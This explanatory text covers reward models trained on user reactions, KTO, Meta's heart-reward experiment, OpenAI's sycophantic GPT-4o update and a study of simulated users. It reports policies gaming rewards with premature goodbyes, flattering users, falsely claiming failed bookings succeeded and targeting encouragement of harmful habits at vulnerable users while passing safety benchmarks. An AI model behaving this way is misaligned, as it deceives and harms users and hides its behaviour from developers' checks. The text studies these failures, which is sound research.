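Whether RewardBench 2 is a good guide depends on how the developer uses the reward model. Malik's team tested 113 reward models with best-of-N sampling. Each reward model selected from 16 responses to each question, all written by the same open model, Tulu 3 8B. The questions came from seven tests of mathematics, code, knowledge and instruction following. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the responses they selected, so the benchmark is a good guide for best-of-N sampling.

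The RewardBench 2 score was a much poorer guide to how well a policy would perform after reinforcement learning. The researchers trained Tulu 3 8B with 17 of the reward models, using PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training, and a version trained with DPO averaged 60.3. Very weak reward models gave worse policies, but those that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 gave policies about as good as the DPO version.

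Two kinds of mismatch mattered more. Results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different line of models than the policy, and some of the highest-scoring reward models then barely improved the policy. They also dropped when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used for reinforcement learning. NVIDIA had the same problem with unfamiliar prompts in Nemotron-Cascade. Best-of-N sampling only selects among responses from an unchanged policy, while reinforcement learning keeps moving the policy towards kinds of responses the reward model may not have been trained on.

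*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the best reward models of the time, a higher score on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after RLHF. Liu and colleagues found that as reward models' scores on that benchmark rose from about 80% to over 90%, their scores on seven newer benchmarks didn't consistently improve. Sixteen of the top 20 models shared a base model or had very similar training data, so much of the apparent progress may have been fitting to that one benchmark. Hou and colleagues report that policies gained much less from PPO than expected from the results of best-of-N sampling with the same reward model.

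Even the link with best-of-N sampling doesn't always hold. Li and colleagues found in image-and-text experiments that a reward model's benchmark rank didn't predict how well it chose among 16 responses. Malik's 113 models ranged from poor to excellent, which makes a strong correlation easier to find than it would be among a few similar models.

Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the training recipe of the top model on the leaderboard rather than just download the model. This means starting from a model related to the policy and using preference pairs that cover the prompts that reinforcement learning will use.

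## How thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions become a score

Annotators judge a small sample of prompts, while users of a deployed product react to answers about whatever they ask. A user reaction, such as a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a heart emoji, is cheap to collect and comes from the person who wanted the answer, but it is harder to turn into a score than a preference pair is.

In a preference pair, both responses answer the same prompt, so the label shows which answer was better. A reaction rates a single response and doesn't show what the user would have thought of another. Users also react without guidelines, so a thumbs-down can mean that a statement is false or that it is true but unwelcome. Because users judge answers to their own prompts, their reactions may favour answers that agree with them.

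The people who react are a self-selected group, and even they rarely react. In 2022, Meta put its chatbot BlenderBot 3 on a public website and let people react to any of its messages. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reports that 31% of users gave any feedback. Users gave a thumbs-up to 2.3% of the bot's messages and a thumbs-down to 2.2%.

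A developer who relies on voluntary reactions has to decide how to interpret replies that get no reaction. Paying people to react to every reply avoids this problem. In *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (Xu, Ung and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers chatted with earlier Meta bots and marked each reply as satisfactory or not. The researchers trained a small classifier on the labels and used it to choose among candidate replies.

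### A yes-or-no classifier

For CharacterFlywheel, Nie and colleagues trained a separate model for each of several user signals. These were a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, a "love" emoji, written feedback, and whether the user sent another message within ten minutes. Most of the models were binary classifiers with this loss:

$$L = -\big[s \log \sigma(u(x, y)) + (1 - s) \log\big(1 - \sigma(u(x, y))\big)\big]$$

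Here $s$ is 1 if the signal occurred and 0 if it didn't, $u(x, y)$ is the model's score, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function from the Bradley–Terry model. A score of −3 means a predicted chance of 5% that the signal occurs.

With enough data, the score approaches the log-odds of a reaction. It therefore has a fixed zero, unlike a Bradley–Terry score, and means the same thing for every prompt. But the likelihood of a reaction depends on much more than the quality of the response.

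Under this loss, silence counts as "no". A developer could instead drop the silent cases and train the classifier to tell thumbs-up from thumbs-down. The two classifiers learn different things, because

$$P(\text{thumbs-up}) = P(\text{any thumb}) \times P(\text{thumbs-up} \mid \text{any thumb})$$

The classifier that counts silence as "no" learns the share of all users who give a thumbs-up, while the other learns only the share of reactions that are positive. Suppose 4% of users react to a birthday poem and 75% of those reactions are positive, so 3% of users give it a thumbs-up. Only 0.5% of users react to a correct answer about a tax form, but 96% of those reactions are positive, so 0.48% of users give it a thumbs-up. The first classifier scores the poem far higher than the tax answer, while the second scores the tax answer higher.

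Messages with no reaction can be counted as a "no" or dropped, and neither choice is clearly right. Crowdworkers rated 82.5% of BlenderBot 3's messages without reactions as good, so a missing reaction is weak evidence of a bad response. Counting it as a "no" also rewards whatever makes people press the button. But dropping these messages would have discarded about 95% of BlenderBot 3's messages, and the classifier would have learned only from responses that got a reaction, though it would also have to score ones that don't.

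### When one response in a thousand gets a reaction

Reactions can be much rarer than they were for BlenderBot 3. About 0.1% of the Meta AI assistant's messages get a "Love" reaction, according to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). A classifier trained on the raw data could reach 99.9% accuracy by always predicting "no". Developers therefore often raise the share of positive examples in the training data, and Han's team raised it to 10%.

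The odds of a reaction are 1 to 999 in real use but 1 to 9 in the training data, which is 111 times as high. If the classifier fits the training data well, it inflates the odds for every response by the same factor. To recover the real odds, a developer divides the predicted odds by 111, or equivalently subtracts ln 111, about 4.7, from the score.

| Predicted probability | Predicted odds | Real odds | Real probability |
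|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 111 | 0.9% |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 9 to 111 | 7.5% |

The correction makes no difference when only the ranking matters. Subtracting 4.7 from every score doesn't change the order of the responses, so best-of-N sampling selects the same one.

The correction matters when a developer forecasts how many reactions a new model will get or averages the predictions to compare two models. Suppose the classifier predicts 50% for every response from model A. For model B, it predicts 90% for half the responses and 10% for the rest. Both models average 50% before the correction, but the corrected averages are 0.9% for A and 3.8% for B.

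The inflation also matters when a developer adds the probability to another reward. A rise in the real chance from 0.1% to 0.9% is less than one percentage point, but on the inflated scale it is 40 points, so a weight chosen for one scale would be badly wrong for the other.

### BlenderBot 3x

BlenderBot 3x, the successor to BlenderBot 3, is an early published example of a chatbot trained using its own users' reactions. Xu and colleagues had 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions from users and 22,928 separate good-or-bad labels from crowdworkers. They dropped messages without feedback and trained classifiers to predict whether a message was good or bad.

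Some users had tried to mislead the bot, so the researchers also tried removing unreliable users. They trained a model on part of the reactions, used it to predict the rest, and repeated this until they had a prediction for every reaction. They removed all of a user's feedback if too large a share of that user's reactions disagreed with the predictions. They then tested the classifiers on messages that three crowdworkers had agreed on.

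| Training labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All user reactions | 80.7% |
| User reactions, unreliable users removed | 82.0% |
| Crowdworkers' labels | 88.8% |
| Crowdworkers' labels and the filtered reactions | 89.2% |

The crowdworkers' labels produced a much better classifier from a quarter as many examples, and adding the users' reactions to them gained only 0.4 points. The test favours the crowdworkers' labels, though, since it measures how well a model predicts the labels of other crowdworkers. Filtering by user has the same weakness as reversing labels that look wrong, because it can remove the reactions of people who consistently want something unusual.

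The reactions were more useful for training a classifier than for training the chatbot directly. A classifier can fill in missing labels and correct some of the wrong ones. In experiments with a 3-billion-parameter version of the chatbot, the team trained it to imitate good responses and used a loss that made the words in bad ones less likely. They then measured how much its answers overlapped with expert-written ones. Training directly on users' reactions lowered the overlap score from 16.5 to 15.2. When a classifier trained on the same reactions labelled all the bot's past messages, the score was 16.8, slightly above the original 16.5. It reached 17.5 with a classifier that also used crowdworkers' labels and safety data.

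Crowdworkers rated 94.4% of the full-size BlenderBot 3x's responses good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. In live use, its thumbs-up rate was 3.47% against 2.12%, and its thumbs-down rate was 1.40% against 1.63%, although these figures come from only 957 conversations. The improvement can't all be due to user reactions, because the classifier behind it was also trained on data from crowdworkers and safety datasets, and the researchers had added rules to catch repeated phrases.

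### Likes, dislikes and errors

The BlenderBot data also shows how far reactions can be trusted, because crowdworkers judged some of the messages that users had marked. They rated 89.7% of the liked messages good. For disliked messages, the share rated good depended on the user's reason: 38.4% for "off topic", 45.8% for "inappropriate", 53.2% for "nonsensical" and 70.5% for "other". The overall share for disliked messages was about half, weighted by how often users gave each reason.

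*Quark Medical Alignment* (2026), on training a medical model, reports a similar pattern. In a random check, 96% of "Like" labels were reasonable, compared with only 76% of "Dislike" labels. To address this, the team used a generative reward model that explains why a user might have liked or disliked the answer before predicting the label.

Developers should not ignore dislikes, which were more informative than likes in the BlenderBot data. Overall, 82.5% of BlenderBot's messages were good, so a thumbs-up added little information. The share was 89.7% among liked messages and about 49% among disliked ones. A like therefore multiplied the odds that a message was good by about 1.8, while a dislike divided them by about five.

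As with annotators' labels, random errors in users' reactions do less lasting damage than errors that many users share. If 70% of the users who react to correct refusals give them a thumbs-down, the classifier will give those refusals only a 30% chance of being good, however many reactions the developer collects.

*CleanRM* (2026) gives a more general version of this argument. Where the error rate is high, wrong labels dominate training and the reward model memorizes them. Developers generally can't estimate the error rates from noisy labels alone, so the method uses a small set of clean labels to calibrate the reward model. The need for clean labels is a good reason to keep paying some annotators even when reactions are plentiful.

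### Four shortcuts

In a small study, Nie and colleagues found that the CharacterFlywheel signal models that predict a thumbs-up and a continued conversation agreed closely with their preference reward model about which chat models were better. But when they looked more closely, they found four biases in the data that would have let a policy earn high scores without giving better answers.

A user's reaction may come after the message that deserves credit for it. Suppose a user asks for a week of dinner ideas and the character asks about allergies. The user answers, gets a good plan and gives it a thumbs-up. The question made the plan possible, but the user didn't react to it, so its label is 0. Over many conversations, the reward model learns that long, concrete answers get reactions and clarifying questions don't. A policy trained on its scores could write a long answer based on assumptions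 about what the user wants, instead of asking.

Reactions also cluster at the end of conversations. A thumbs-up there may be for the whole conversation, but the training data attaches it to the last message, which is often a warm goodbye. Flattery and farewells then get high scores wherever they appear. Nie's team compares the result to the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT.

Another bias comes from what people use the product for. The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed a great deal between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. Suppose 90% of reactions are positive for one use and 50% for another, with equally many reactions to each. A model that scored responses only by use would place a random liked response above a random disliked one 74% of the time, counting ties as half. Within either use, the figure would be 50%, the same as chance. A developer who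 checked only the pooled figure could easily think the model had learned something about quality.

The last shortcut is judging by the mood of earlier turns. A user who has just written "haha, I love this" is likely to react well to almost any response. The signal models gave such signs of satisfaction too much weight relative to the response they were supposed to judge.

The biases from history and use should mostly cancel when a developer compares responses to one prompt, because those responses share the same history and usually the same use. These biases still weaken the reward model, since it may have learned little else, and they distort any fixed cut-off. Length and farewells vary between responses, so a policy can exploit those biases directly.

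Nie and colleagues ranked sampled responses for supervised fine-tuning using the preference model as the main score and the thumbs-up and continuation models as extra scores. They decided against using the signal models as rewards in reinforcement learning, where a flawed score can do more damage than when it ranks a few existing responses. A preference pair would also avoid most of these problems, because both responses come at the same point in the same conversation.

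### Training a policy on unpaired labels

A developer can also skip the classifier and train the policy directly on good and bad labels. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for this, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which doesn't need the paired responses that DPO requires. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

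For each response, KTO takes the logarithm from the KL penalty, $g = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$, which shows how much more likely training has made the response. The reference point $z$ is the KL divergence, or the policy's average $g$. The loss is

$$L = \begin{cases} w_{\text{good}}\big[1 - \sigma\big(\beta(g - z)\big)\big] & \text{if the response is good} \\ w_{\text{bad}}\big[1 - \sigma\big(\beta(z - g)\big)\big] & \text{if the response is bad} \end{cases}$$

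Training therefore pushes good responses above the reference point and bad ones below it. If a good response has $g = 5$, the reference point $z$ is 2, $\beta$ is 0.1 and the weight is 1, the loss is 0.43. If the policy drifts in a way that raises both $g$ and $z$ by 5, the loss is still 0.43. To reduce it, the policy has to learn what distinguishes the good response from its other responses.

Calculating the reference point $z$ exactly would require sampling from the policy throughout training, which is slow. The researchers estimate it by matching each prompt in a batch with the response to a different prompt and averaging $g$ over these mismatched pairs. If the average is negative, they use zero. Leaving out $z$ lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 53.5 to 49.5.

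KTO also treats surprising labels differently from the Bradley–Terry loss, whose gradient is largest on pairs that the model confidently ranks the wrong way. KTO's gradient with respect to $g$ is largest when $g$ equals $z$ and shrinks as $g$ moves away in either direction. With $\beta = 0.1$, it is 0.025 at $g = z$ and only 0.0007 for a good response whose $g$ is 50 below $z$. This helps if someone hit the wrong button, but if the label is right and the example is merely difficult, the policy fails to learn from it. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a smaller $\beta$ and more passes through the data for such difficult examples.

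The weights handle unequal numbers of good and bad labels. The researchers recommend choosing them so that

$$1 \le \frac{w_{\text{good}}\, n_{\text{good}}}{w_{\text{bad}}\, n_{\text{bad}}} \le 1.5$$

where $n$ is the number of examples of each kind. With ten bad examples for every good one and a bad weight of 1, the good weight should be between 10 and 15. For tasks where avoiding harm matters more, such as preventing toxic answers, they suggest that a ratio below 1 may work better.

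In tests on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO. It still beat DPO on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model after the researchers discarded 90% of the good examples. In another test, they kept only one response per prompt, which removed 72% of the data. The policy trained with KTO on the remaining data beat the reference answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for DPO on the full set of pairs. The confidence intervals overlap, so the safest conclusion is that KTO lost little or nothing by training without pairs.

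These results don't show that KTO can cope with real reactions, because the labels came from ordinary preference datasets, with chosen responses relabelled as good and rejected ones as bad. No labels were missing, and they weren't concentrated at the end of conversations. The researchers recommend KTO when feedback is already in yes-or-no form, especially if one label is much more common, and DPO for preference pairs with little noise or contradiction. KTO also doesn't give the developer a reward model to score new responses or fill in missing labels, the step that helped most in the BlenderBot experiments.

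### Feedback in follow-up messages

Users who never click a button often say what they think in their next message. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, read 223 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats with 25 models, and found feedback in 77 of them. They sorted the 101 cases into five types:

| What the user did | Cases |
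|---|---|
| Repeated or rephrased the request | 37 |
| Asked for clarification or missing detail | 24 |
| Pointed out an error and how to correct it | 18 |
| Pointed out an error without correcting it | 13 |
| Praised or thanked the model | 9 |

Users complain more often than they give praise because correcting the model may get them a better answer, while thanking it gets them nothing more.

The researchers then had a language model search the whole collection for feedback, and it flagged 173,859 examples, about 15 negative for each positive. The search was quite inaccurate. On the conversations the researchers had labeled themselves, only 43% of what it flagged was feedback, and it found 58% of the real cases. Even so, a human judge preferred models trained to imitate the praised responses over the original models 69–81.5% of the time. The original models had not been trained as assistants,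 so many other collections of decent conversations would probably have helped too.

A written complaint can also be used to produce the alternative response that a thumbs-down lacks. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used WildChat-1M, the collection of ChatGPT conversations that also supplied prompts for HelpSteer3. By their count, 26.5% of user messages repeated a request with some form of feedback, and only 1.25% expressed praise. When a user wrote something like "Could you provide more details?", the researchers had a model revise its earlier response to address the feedback. The revision and the earlier response formed a preference pair for the original request, and the researchers trained a policy on these pairs with DPO.

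The researchers discarded revisions that a reward model scored below the original, and found that filtering for quality was essential. In a separate mathematics test, pairs built this way raised a model's average score on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5 to 31.8, but the users in that test were simulated and always pointed to a real mistake.

### How useful are the complaints?

Feedback from real users is less dependable. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that prompts followed by praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. Some users praised a model for complying with a request it should have refused. In LMSYS, many of the praised responses came from jailbreak attempts, in which users encouraged the model to continue. Training on praise without checking the prompts would reward the model for complying with such requests.

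The researchers also tested several ways of training on the feedback. One was KTO, which treated praised responses as good and criticized ones as bad. In the others, GPT-4o mini rewrote the criticized responses, using either the original request alone or both the request and the user's complaint, and two 7-billion-parameter models learned to imitate the rewrites. These are the scores for training on WildChat. MT-Bench has 80 short, two-part questions, and WildBench has longer, more detailed requests from real users.

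| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| KTO on praise and criticism | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| Rewrites without the complaint | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| Rewrites with the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

KTO helped Mistral but did little for Vicuna. Including the complaint improved results on the short questions but worsened them on the detailed ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that users already state what they want in WildBench requests, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes follows the requests less closely.

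A complaint may also reflect only one person's needs. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan hasn't shown that the first recipe was bad. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), a language model judged that 47.9% of users' complaints and corrections should apply to everyone who asks the same question. A human reviewer checked a sample of these judgments and agreed with 86% of them.

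The same paper argues that the remaining feedback is more useful than earlier tests suggested, and that the AI judges in those tests were partly responsible for the underestimate. The researchers planted errors in good answers. For example, they removed the condition from a database command so that it deleted every account instead of only inactive ones. Two models then tried to improve the answers with and without feedback, and did the same with real conversations.

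| Model and data | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, planted errors | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real complaints | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B, real complaints | 26% | 53% |

The researchers next took the cases in which only the version written with feedback had fixed the problem and asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which version was better. For planted errors, it chose the corrected version 80.9% of the time when Qwen had written both versions, but only 54.6% of the time when Gemini 3 Flash had. For real complaints, it chose the corrected version 54% of the time for Qwen and 34% for Gemini 3 Flash.

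The results for planted errors are more reliable than those for real complaints. The automatic check of whether an answer was fixed agreed well with human annotators on planted errors (kappa = 0.81). On real complaints, kappa was only 0.24, so some of the answers counted as fixed may not have been better.

If the finding holds, it is a problem for anyone who cleans user feedback automatically. Jin's team removed revisions that a reward model scored below the original, and the BlenderBot team removed users who often disagreed with a classifier. Both filters catch bad data, but they can also remove corrections that the filtering model can't yet recognize. Having people check a sample of the rejected examples would show how often this happens.

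## What models learn when trained to earn approval from users

Developers can train a classifier to predict user reactions and use its output as a reward in reinforcement learning. The policy then learns to write answers that the classifier predicts users will like, which may not be better answers. Meta tried this on its assistant in 2025 and published the results, including what went wrong.

### Training an assistant to earn hearts

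Han and colleagues worked with the "Love" reaction, a heart that users of Meta AI can add to a message. They chose it partly because people who gave more hearts were more likely to come back. Among new users, giving hearts at a rate ten percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in the thumbs-up rate was associated with 5% higher odds, and in the thumbs-down rate with 7% lower odds. These are correlations, so they don't show that a model earning more hearts would bring more people back.

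The team built the reward model from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and trained it on 1 million examples. Each example contained up to ten turns of conversation, a response, and a label for whether the user had added a heart. In a test on later conversations, the model scored a response with a heart above one without a heart 85% of the time.

The lack of preference pairs probably did little harm by itself. In a side experiment on Anthropic's helpfulness data, the researchers kept one response per prompt, labelled it good or bad, and trained a classifier. It was only about 3% less accurate at picking preferred responses than a Bradley–Terry model trained on the full pairs. A developer with careful labels can therefore manage without pairs. Hearts differ from careful labels because they depend on when and why people choose to give them.

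To test whether the reward model could predict user reactions, the team had ten versions of the assistant answer the same 10,000 prompts. The versions' average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in the rate of heart reactions that Meta had measured in live use. None of the ten versions had trained directly on hearts, so the predictions can still fail for a model trained to raise the reward model's score.

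The next experiment used the score in training. A 70-billion-parameter policy learned from three reward models, one each for helpfulness, safety and hearts. For each prompt, the policy generated four responses and trained on the one a reward model scored highest, with a KL penalty to limit drift. Three versions of the policy all gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, but the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

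| Measure | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average predicted chance of a heart | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Change in live heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million responses to 1,097 and 1,280. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain runs from less than 1% to 19%, and is probably too narrow because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, though one user may send many. The larger gain is much more certain. The predicted chance of a heart had risen by 18% and 33%, so the predictions remained reasonably accurate under training. Users did give more hearts, unlike in cases where the score rises but the outcome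 it predicts does not.

Han's team describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%. These percentages mean little because the zero point of a Bradley–Terry score is arbitrary, but differences in score can be converted into win rates. If the gap were the same on every prompt, a loss of 0.25 points would mean that the version trained without hearts won 56% of comparisons with the high-weight version. A loss of 0.07 points would mean that it won 52% of comparisons with the lower-weight version. The loss at the lower weight was therefore small, at least as measured by the helpfulness model.

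Average response length changed by no more than 2%, so the policy didn't earn hearts by writing more. It became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The heart model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and it gave low scores to some correct refusals because people rarely like being refused. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier barely helped, so the team left those examples in and relied on the separate safety reward.

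### Why "bye" paid

A heart often comes at the end of a conversation, as a thumbs-up does in CharacterFlywheel. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The user had usually got what they came for and was leaving, which explains both the goodbye and the heart, but the labels recorded only that the two occurred together.

During training, the policy can say goodbye without having satisfied the user. In one of the paper's examples, a user greets the assistant, which replies that it was nice chatting and wishes them a wonderful day. In another, a user types gibberish and the high-weight version says goodbye turn after turn. The heart model had access to the conversation history, so it could in principle have learned that farewells belong at the end. But the earlier assistant presumably said goodbye to very few people who had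 just arrived, so there would have been little evidence that such farewells don't earn hearts.

The training setup made this easier. Each reward model had its own set of prompts, so the helpfulness model didn't score the responses that the policy wrote to earn hearts. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without hearts. For example, when a user said their day was going badly, the original response ended by asking what was on their mind, while the one with the higher heart score offered a list of resources instead.

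The word "bye" accounts for little of the 28% gain. It appeared in about an additional 2% of responses, and if each of those was twice as likely as average to get a heart, the total number of hearts would rise by about 2%. Most of the gain must have come from the warmer tone, from farewells that don't use the word, or from something nobody measured. A gradual shift from information towards reassurance would be much harder to notice than repeated goodbyes, which are easy to count and obviously silly.

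### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a more serious version of the problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says it also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had also changed how it used memory and fresher data, among other changes. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had reduced the influence of its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy under control. It said that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses and had likely amplified the shift. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

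A new signal can teach a model to agree with users even if it has less weight than the main reward. Suppose the main reward scores correcting the user 1 point above agreeing, and the thumbs signal scores agreeing 2 points above correcting. If the main reward has a weight of 0.8 and the thumbs signal 0.2, correcting leads by 0.4 points. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, agreeing leads by 0.2 points. The policy then learns to agree, and training can amplify this small lead into a large change in behaviour. These numbers are illustrative because OpenAI hasn't published its weights.

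OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in a live test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' concerns against the positive results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

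The live test was a weak check because it relied on much the same evidence as the training. OpenAI's live tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two responses, and usage. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-up by flattering people will do well on a test that counts thumbs-up, so a good result provides almost no evidence about whether the flattery is a problem. The testers' impressions were less precise but came from a different source.

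OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had decided the behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a fuller account in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with current and former employees. Four employees said that users in the live test preferred this version's responses and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that the version was too eager to validate people and keep them talking. According to the article, staff later concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This explanation is simpler than OpenAI's published one, which attributes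 the problem to several changes.

The article reports that the restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that the last couple of updates made the chatbot too flattering. The new reward signal was added in April, so it can't explain flattery in the March version and was probably not the only cause of the sycophancy.

### What OpenAI has said since

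OpenAI's first statement on the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In a longer account a few days later, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when live tests look good. It did not promise to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and said that a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong".

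*What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (OpenAI, August 2025) reports that the company had changed how it used feedback and was working on measures of long-term usefulness. The post doesn't describe the change, so outsiders can't tell whether thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings still serve as a reward. According to the post, OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

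Return rates cover a longer period than a thumbs-up, but they have a similar weakness. People may return to an assistant because it solves their problems or because it always takes their side, and return rates don't distinguish the two. The employees said the sycophantic update raised return rates. Han's team also found that long-term outcomes such as retention are much harder to predict from a single response, so a developer can't easily turn them into a reward.

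OpenAI also collected user preferences in pairs. The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* reports that GPT-4o learned from comparisons that ChatGPT showed users millions of times a day. According to people involved in the training, early versions trained heavily on such signals were not noticeably better at science or reasoning. Paired comparisons avoid many of the accidents of timing that affect hearts, but users can still choose the more flattering response.

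### Simulated users who reward harm

Developers step in when they notice a problem, so real deployments can't show how far a policy would go to earn approval. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) studied this with simulated users. The policy was Llama 3 8B, which had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its responses from 1 to 10.

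The researchers treated the conversations with the top sixteenth of ratings as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the policy on these with KTO, the method for unpaired labels described earlier, then collected new conversations and repeated the process. There was no separate reward for accuracy or safety. They used four kinds of conversation:

| Situation | What earned high ratings | What the policy learned |
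|---|---|---|
| A user wants to give in to a harmful habit | Support for doing it | To encourage the habit |
| A booking fails, but the user can't see the error | Not hearing about the error | To claim success or talk the user out of booking |
| A user is unsure about trying something harmful | A good first experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
| A user asks a politically loaded question | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

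Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew worse with more training. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned it too.

In the first experiments, every user rewarded the bad behaviour. This is plausible for the failed booking, since no user could see the error, but much less plausible for the harmful habits, since many people who ask for help with gambling would mark down a reply that told them to keep going. The team therefore repeated the harmful-habits experiment with two kinds of user, one that rewarded encouragement and one that did not. Background notes given to the policy described the first kind as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot and the second as independent.

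Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the policy learned to encourage them and to give everyone else appropriate advice. When the researchers changed only the character traits in a user's notes, the same policy switched from one kind of advice to the other. It also learned to do this when the notes distinguished the two groups by something other than gullibility.

This kind of targeting is hard to see in average ratings. Suppose 98% of users rate good advice 8 and encouragement 4, while the vulnerable 2% do the reverse. A policy that gives everyone good advice averages 7.92, and one that gives the vulnerable users encouragement instead averages 8, a difference a developer would hardly notice. Training can still produce the targeted policy, because each response gets its own rating and the policy can learn to respond differently to each kind of user. Paid annotators are harder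 to exploit in this way, since the policy usually has no information about the person who will rate its response.

The researchers tried two safeguards. One was to mix in preference data about helpfulness and safety. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the added data made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the models' scores on public safety tests. A developer relying on those tests could have concluded that the problem was solved.

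The other safeguard was to have GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter worked well in every task. In the booking task, it stopped the policy from lying about success, but the policy learned instead to raise doubts about the trip, which the filter was less likely to catch. In the tasks about harmful habits and political questions, the filter could identify the bad responses, but the policy still learned to produce them from the borderline cases that remained.

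Scores on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often did not change after training, and did not change at all when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement. A general test is unlikely to contain the cues that trigger the behaviour, so a developer would need to look for it in conversations from the training traffic, especially those with users who give unusually high ratings.

How well these results apply to real products is debatable. Williams and colleagues chose situations where they expected trouble, the booking tool failed every time, and the simulated users' ratings depended on the researchers' prompts. The models are also small and now old. The experiment shows that the incentive is enough to produce targeted harm when nothing else in the reward opposes it. It doesn't estimate how often that happens in systems like Meta's, where helpfulness and safety rewards discourage such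 harm.

### Is a user's approval worth having?

The first argument for using users' reactions is that the assistant is meant to serve users. Annotators follow a developer's guidelines, and Han's team argue that the annotators' judgments may not reflect what ordinary users care about. The BlenderBot 3 data showed that negative reactions are also informative.

Some users' approval also lasts. Fortune (2026) reported that after OpenAI said it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, users protested that its successor was colder. OpenAI said 0.1% of ChatGPT users, about 100,000 people by Fortune's estimate, still used the old model every day. They kept choosing it although newer models were available. That doesn't prove it was good for them, but a developer needs some evidence to dismiss such a preference as a mistake.

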